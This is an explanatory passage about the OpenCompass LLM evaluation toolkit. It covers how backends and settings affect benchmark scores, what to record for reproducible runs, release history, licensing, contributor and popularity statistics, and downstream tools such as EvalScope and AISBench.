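*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, August 2026) found that the effect of the inference engine depends heavily on the model. With greedy decoding, vLLM matched the Hugging Face baseline almost exactly for small Llama and Gemma models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, vLLM's scores differed from the baseline by 2.5 points on average, and the difference was statistically significant on 10 of 11 metrics. Individual answers often changed more than the total scores, because new mistakes partly cancelled out new correct answers.

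Default settings added further differences. vLLM stopped after 16 new tokens and Hugging Face after 20, while Ollama had no limit. OpenCompass' ready-made model entries avoid this problem by setting their own limit. Masoudian and colleagues tested only three models of about one billion parameters on one consumer GPU, so the effects may differ in size for larger models.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can also alter a model's responses, especially those of reasoning models. An OpenCompass user who changes the batch size to save time may therefore change the score slightly.

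### What to record

OpenCompass' *Guide to Reproducing CompassAcademic Leaderboard Results* points to `eval_academic_leaderboard_REALTIME.py`, the configuration behind the team's academic leaderboard. The user adds a model, fills in the access details for CompassVerifier-32B as judge and runs the file. Commonly used settings include a temperature of 0.6 and an output limit of 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. Temperature controls how random the model's choices are, so at 0.6 an identical second run can give different answers, and several runs are needed to see how much the score varies.

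The team changes this file as datasets and the software change, and updates existing leaderboard results to match. A reference to the file therefore needs to specify a commit, which is one saved state of the repository. The copy that OpenCompass saves in `configs/` helps, but if a separate server runs the model, the copy may omit the server's version and launch options.

Researchers often leave such details out. Pape and colleagues examined 9,018 conference papers that had used local models, and of the 2,257 that came without code, only 36% named the backend. Their reporting advice, combined with the settings specific to OpenCompass, gives this list:

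| Part of the run | What to record |
|---|---|
| Evaluation software | OpenCompass version or commit, saved configuration |
| Test | Dataset configuration, version code, data version, final prompt after both templates |
| Local model | Exact weights, numerical precision, chat template |
| Commercial model | Provider, exact model name, date, all request settings |
| Backend | Name, version, GPU type and number, batch size, optimisations such as caching |
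| Generation | Temperature, other sampling settings, output limit, number of runs |
| Scoring | Extraction rule, evaluator and its mode, judge model, judge prompt and settings |
| Results | Every response and verdict, as well as the total |

The saved responses are especially valuable for commercial models, which a vendor can change or withdraw. Even if the inference can't be repeated a year later, anyone who has the responses can still check the scoring.

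## Releases, licence, contributors and use

### Release history

OpenCompass has never reached version 1.0. Its package versions run from the 0.1 series in 2023 to 0.5.5 in November 2026, and the team announces most new features by date rather than by version.

During 2023 the 0.1 series mainly added support for more models and datasets. OpenCompass' 2023 changelog lists support for GPT-4 on 5 August, for LMDeploy on 10 August, and in November for commercial models from Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and other Chinese companies. Version 0.1.3 added LongBench and LEval, which test models on long texts, according to OpenCompass' *Releases*. Version 0.1.8, released on 13 November, let users load datasets from local disks without an internet connection. Users had to download every dataset again to get accurate results, so scores from before and after the update may not be comparable.

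The 0.1 series could also test models on images. The team added MMBench, SEED-Bench and several other image benchmarks in August 2023, and released VLMEvalKit as a separate toolkit in December. According to the changelog, the team removed image testing from OpenCompass in April 2024 and moved the code to VLMEvalKit. For the next 28 months, anyone who wanted both text and image scores had to run two toolkits.

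The team announced "OpenCompass 2.0" in January 2024, between those two steps. The name referred to the platform, not to a package version. Later that year the team was still publishing versions such as 0.2.4. That version let several LLM judges rate the same open-ended answers and added APPS and TACO, two of the code benchmarks that now need Python 3.10. RepositoryStats' *open-compass / opencompass* (2024) lists 0.3.5, released on 4 November 2024, as the latest of 28 releases.

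On 20 June 2024, the team added a command-line option for switching between Hugging Face, LMDeploy and vLLM. The next large change was to scoring. In February 2025, the team added `GenericLLMEvaluator`, which scores answers with an LLM judge, and `MATHVerifyEvaluator`, which scores mathematical answers. On 1 April, it added `CascadeEvaluator`, which combines rules with an LLM judge.

The 2026 changelog mostly covers how OpenCompass interacts with models. The team added `RawPromptTemplate` and concurrent inference in March. In May it added a tool that checks new runs or saved results for repetitive or looping output. This helps to explain low scores, because a model stuck in a loop can reach its output limit without giving an answer, and the results table doesn't distinguish this from a wrong answer.

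The toolkit added multi-round inference on 27 July, along with Multi-IF, a dataset that tests whether a model keeps following instructions over several turns. In multi-round inference, the model's own earlier replies become part of the conversation, so an early mistake can affect later answers. Two months earlier, the paper *OpenCompass* had described only static multi-turn prompts, in which the dataset supplies the earlier turns, and had listed multi-turn dialogue as future work.

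VLMEvalKit's datasets and metrics became available from OpenCompass on 25 August 2026, though VLMEvalKit remains a separate toolkit. The announcement describes inference through interfaces in OpenAI's format, so a user with a local vision model will probably have to start it as a server first. The integration also requires the optional packages in `opencompass[vlm]`. In September the team updated its recommended settings for commercial models and reorganised the Chinese and English documentation.

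Version 0.5.5 reached PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, in the first half of November 2026. On 31 October, Ecosyste.ms (2026) still listed 0.5.4, then about two months old, as the latest version. The repository had changed considerably since that release. Trendshift's *open-compass/opencompass* (2026), a page that tracks daily activity, shows 49 merged pull requests (proposed changes that the team accepted) between 22 September and 28 October. OpenCompass recommends installing from source to get the latest features.

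A single PyPI account, belonging to OpenMMLab, publishes the package along with MMEngine and LMDeploy, as PyPI's *OpenMMLab* shows. PyPI has no provenance record for version 0.5.5, which would be a signed statement linking the uploaded files to a particular source and build. Users can check a download against the checksums on PyPI, but these don't confirm that the file matches the code on GitHub. A user who needs that assurance can build the package from a chosen commit.

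### What the licence covers

The team publishes OpenCompass under the Apache License 2.0. Anyone may use, change and redistribute the code, including in commercial products, without paying or publishing their changes. Contributors also license any of their patents that their own contributions would otherwise infringe. A user who sues someone, claiming that the software infringes a patent, loses that patent licence.

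Most of the licence's duties apply only when someone passes the code on. They then have to include a copy of the licence, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. If the original includes a NOTICE file, they also have to pass on its attributions. A company that adapts OpenCompass only for internal tests has none of these duties. The licence gives no warranty and no general right to use the project's name as a brand.

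Besides the code from OpenICL, the team adapted some datasets and prompts from chain-of-thought-hub and instruct-eval. Contributors to all three projects keep the copyright in what they wrote, so anyone who redistributes OpenCompass has to preserve their notices as well.

The Apache licence covers the software but not the datasets or models that a run downloads. It lets a company sell a product that contains OpenCompass, but the company can't assume that it may include C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions whose Creative Commons licence forbids commercial use. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3 came out need separate permission from Meta to use that model. More than 100 datasets are available, so checking the terms of each one in a large run is tedious.

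### Who writes the code

Ecosyste.ms counted 1,279 commits (saved changes to the code) by 209 committers in late October 2026. In the preceding year, 63 people made 254 commits. To measure how widely the work is spread, it uses the Development Distribution Score. If C is the total number of commits and $c_{\max}$ is the number by the most active committer, then

$$\mathrm{DDS} = 1 - \frac{c_{\max}}{C}$$

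A score near 0 means that one person wrote nearly everything. Over the project's lifetime the score is 0.892, so the top committer, who uses the name Myhs_phz, wrote about 11% of the commits (138 of 1,279). For the past year the score is 0.583, so one person wrote about 42% (106 of 254). Only three people have made at least 106 commits to OpenCompass. Myhs_phz is most likely the past year's top committer, since the other two have totals of 112 and 110 and would have had to make almost all of their commits in that year.

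The score depends only on the top committer, so it can hide a small core group. The ten most active committers wrote 794 commits, or 62% of the total, while the other 199 averaged between two and three each. The team's paper lists at least four of the ten by name among its 30 authors. OpenCompass has many outside contributors, but a small group does most of the work, and for the past year the project has relied heavily on one person.

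Commits also vary in size, from a spelling fix to a new benchmark. The number of committers is approximate too, because someone who commits under two email addresses can count as two people. This may be why Trendshift shows only 173 contributors.

The pace of commits has slowed since the early days but has been steady recently. RepositoryStats had counted 750 commits by 6 November 2024, about 44 a month since the repository's creation. The next 529 took almost two years, or about 22 a month, and were split almost evenly between the first year and the second.

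By late October 2026, the team had merged 1,343 of 1,838 pull requests (73%). Ecosyste.ms counts only 93 merged in the past year, which is probably too low. RepositoryStats had counted 736 by November 2024, so the team merged about 607 over the next two years. If it merged only 93 in the second year, it must have merged more than 500 in the first, yet the number of commits was nearly the same in both years. Trendshift also counted 49 merged in five weeks, which is more than half of Ecosyste.ms's figure for the whole year.

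Pull requests take an average of 23 days to close, and issues (bug reports, questions and requests) take six months. The average for issues over the past year is three months, but this is weak evidence that issues are being closed faster. It probably covers only issues opened during that year, none of which can have taken longer than twelve months. Both issue averages also leave out issues that are still open, so they understate how long people wait.

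Users now open far fewer issues. They had opened 542 by November 2024, about 32 a month, but have since opened only about six a month, bringing the total to 692 by late October 2026. The software may have become more stable, or fewer people may be trying it for the first time. Some questions may also have moved to the project's Discord and WeChat groups, which these counts don't include.

### Stars, forks and downloads

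A star on GitHub is a bookmark that any account holder can add with one click. It records interest in a project, and many people who star one never install it. OpenCompass' count has kept growing, but more slowly:

| Date | Stars | Forks | Average new stars per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2024 | 4,046 | 428 | 7.9 (since June 2023) |
| Mid-June 2026 | 7,047 | 780 | 5.1 |
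| 28 October 2026 | 7,554 | 894 | 3.7 |

The mid-June figures are from Good First Issue's *open-compass repositories*. Trendshift's daily counts show the decline continuing, with 153 new stars in the 61 days to 21 November 2026, or 2.5 a day.

Forking, by contrast, has sped up. A fork is a copy of the repository under another account, which outsiders usually make before they propose a change. OpenCompass gained 74 forks in the same 61 days, twice the daily rate between November 2024 and June 2026. But only 270 people had ever opened a pull request by late October, so most of the 894 forks at that time belonged to accounts that had never proposed a change. Some of these forks may contain private adaptations, and others are probably idle.

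Ecosyste.ms also reports 3,033 downloads from PyPI in a month. The number of users could be higher or lower, because this figure excludes people who install from source but includes repeat downloads. An automated test that reinstalls the package every night, for example, adds about 30 downloads a month.

EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness is a useful comparison because Star History's *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (2026) has figures from one day after Trendshift's:

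| Measure | OpenCompass, 21 November 2026 | LM Evaluation Harness, 22 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repository created | June 2023 | August 2020 |
| Stars | 7,600 | 14,500 |
| Forks | 939 | 3,800 |
| Contributors | 173 | 460 |
| New stars in the latest week | 16 | 55 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | MIT |

The Harness has nearly twice as many stars as OpenCompass and about four times as many forks. Much of the difference in stars comes from the Harness being older, since both projects have averaged a little over 2,000 a year. Recently, though, the Harness has gained stars about three times as fast. It is also below version 1.0, and EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), the page for its May release, still classifies it as alpha software.

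Stars don't necessarily track development activity. Star History records no pushes (uploads of new code) to the Harness in the week when it gained those 55 stars, while the OpenCompass team merged three pull requests in almost the same week. One week is too short a period to judge a project's health. Comparing how concentrated the work is among each project's contributors would be more informative, but Ecosyste.ms' commit data for the Harness are out of date and list only 59 committers.

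### Who uses it

Much of the documented use of OpenCompass is by its own team. The team's paper includes scores for 52 models on six benchmarks, taken from the academic leaderboard. The changelog lists support for the benchmarks used with Shanghai AI Laboratory's own models, Intern-S1 and Intern-S1-Pro.

In August and September 2023, the OpenCompass team announced that the makers of TigerBot and Baichuan2, two families of Chinese language models, had adopted the toolkit to evaluate their models systematically. The announcements don't show whether either group still uses it three years later.

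The project's front page also says that Meta AI has "recommended" OpenCompass, which overstates what Meta wrote, and refers readers to Meta's *Get started with Llama*. The *Validation* section of Meta's Llama documentation lists OpenCompass as one of four evaluation projects, with the LM Evaluation Harness, HELM and BIG-bench. It doesn't rank them, and it gives more detail on the Harness. The listing was still there in April 2026, and *Get started with Llama* still linked to a validation guide that August.

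Tools that other groups have built from OpenCompass are stronger evidence, because someone had to study the code and decide to maintain a version of it. One is EvalScope, an evaluation framework from ModelScope, Alibaba's platform for sharing models and datasets. Its developers customised the OpenCompass source code and released the result as a separate package, ms-opencompass. According to EvalScope's guide to this backend, *OpenCompass*, the changes make runs easier to configure and launch. The model can run on vLLM, LMDeploy, Ollama or another server that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. A later release of EvalScope still lists OpenCompass as a backend, alongside VLMEvalKit.

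AISBench is closer to the original. Its documentation resembles that of OpenCompass, and its developers state in AISBench's *Coming Soon* that they developed their code by extending OpenCompass. They kept its configuration system, dataset structure and way of connecting to models, so an OpenCompass user will find much of AISBench familiar. They also added performance tests, which measure how long a model server takes to respond and how much it can process under heavy load. A company can use these to check whether its servers can handle demand before it offers a model to customers.

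AISBench is in turn used with Huawei's hardware and software. The documentation of MindSpore, Huawei's deep learning framework, recommends AISBench for evaluating models that run as a service. vLLM's *Using AISBench* explains how to use it with the version of vLLM for Huawei's Ascend processors.

None of this appears in OpenCompass' own statistics. Ecosyste.ms lists no packages that depend on `opencompass`, because EvalScope installs its own edition and AISBench has its own repository. Downloads of those tools don't count towards the 3,033. Yet someone who follows the vLLM guide runs software developed from OpenCompass, and the guide's command for downloading C-Eval fetches the questions from OpenCompass' ModelScope account.
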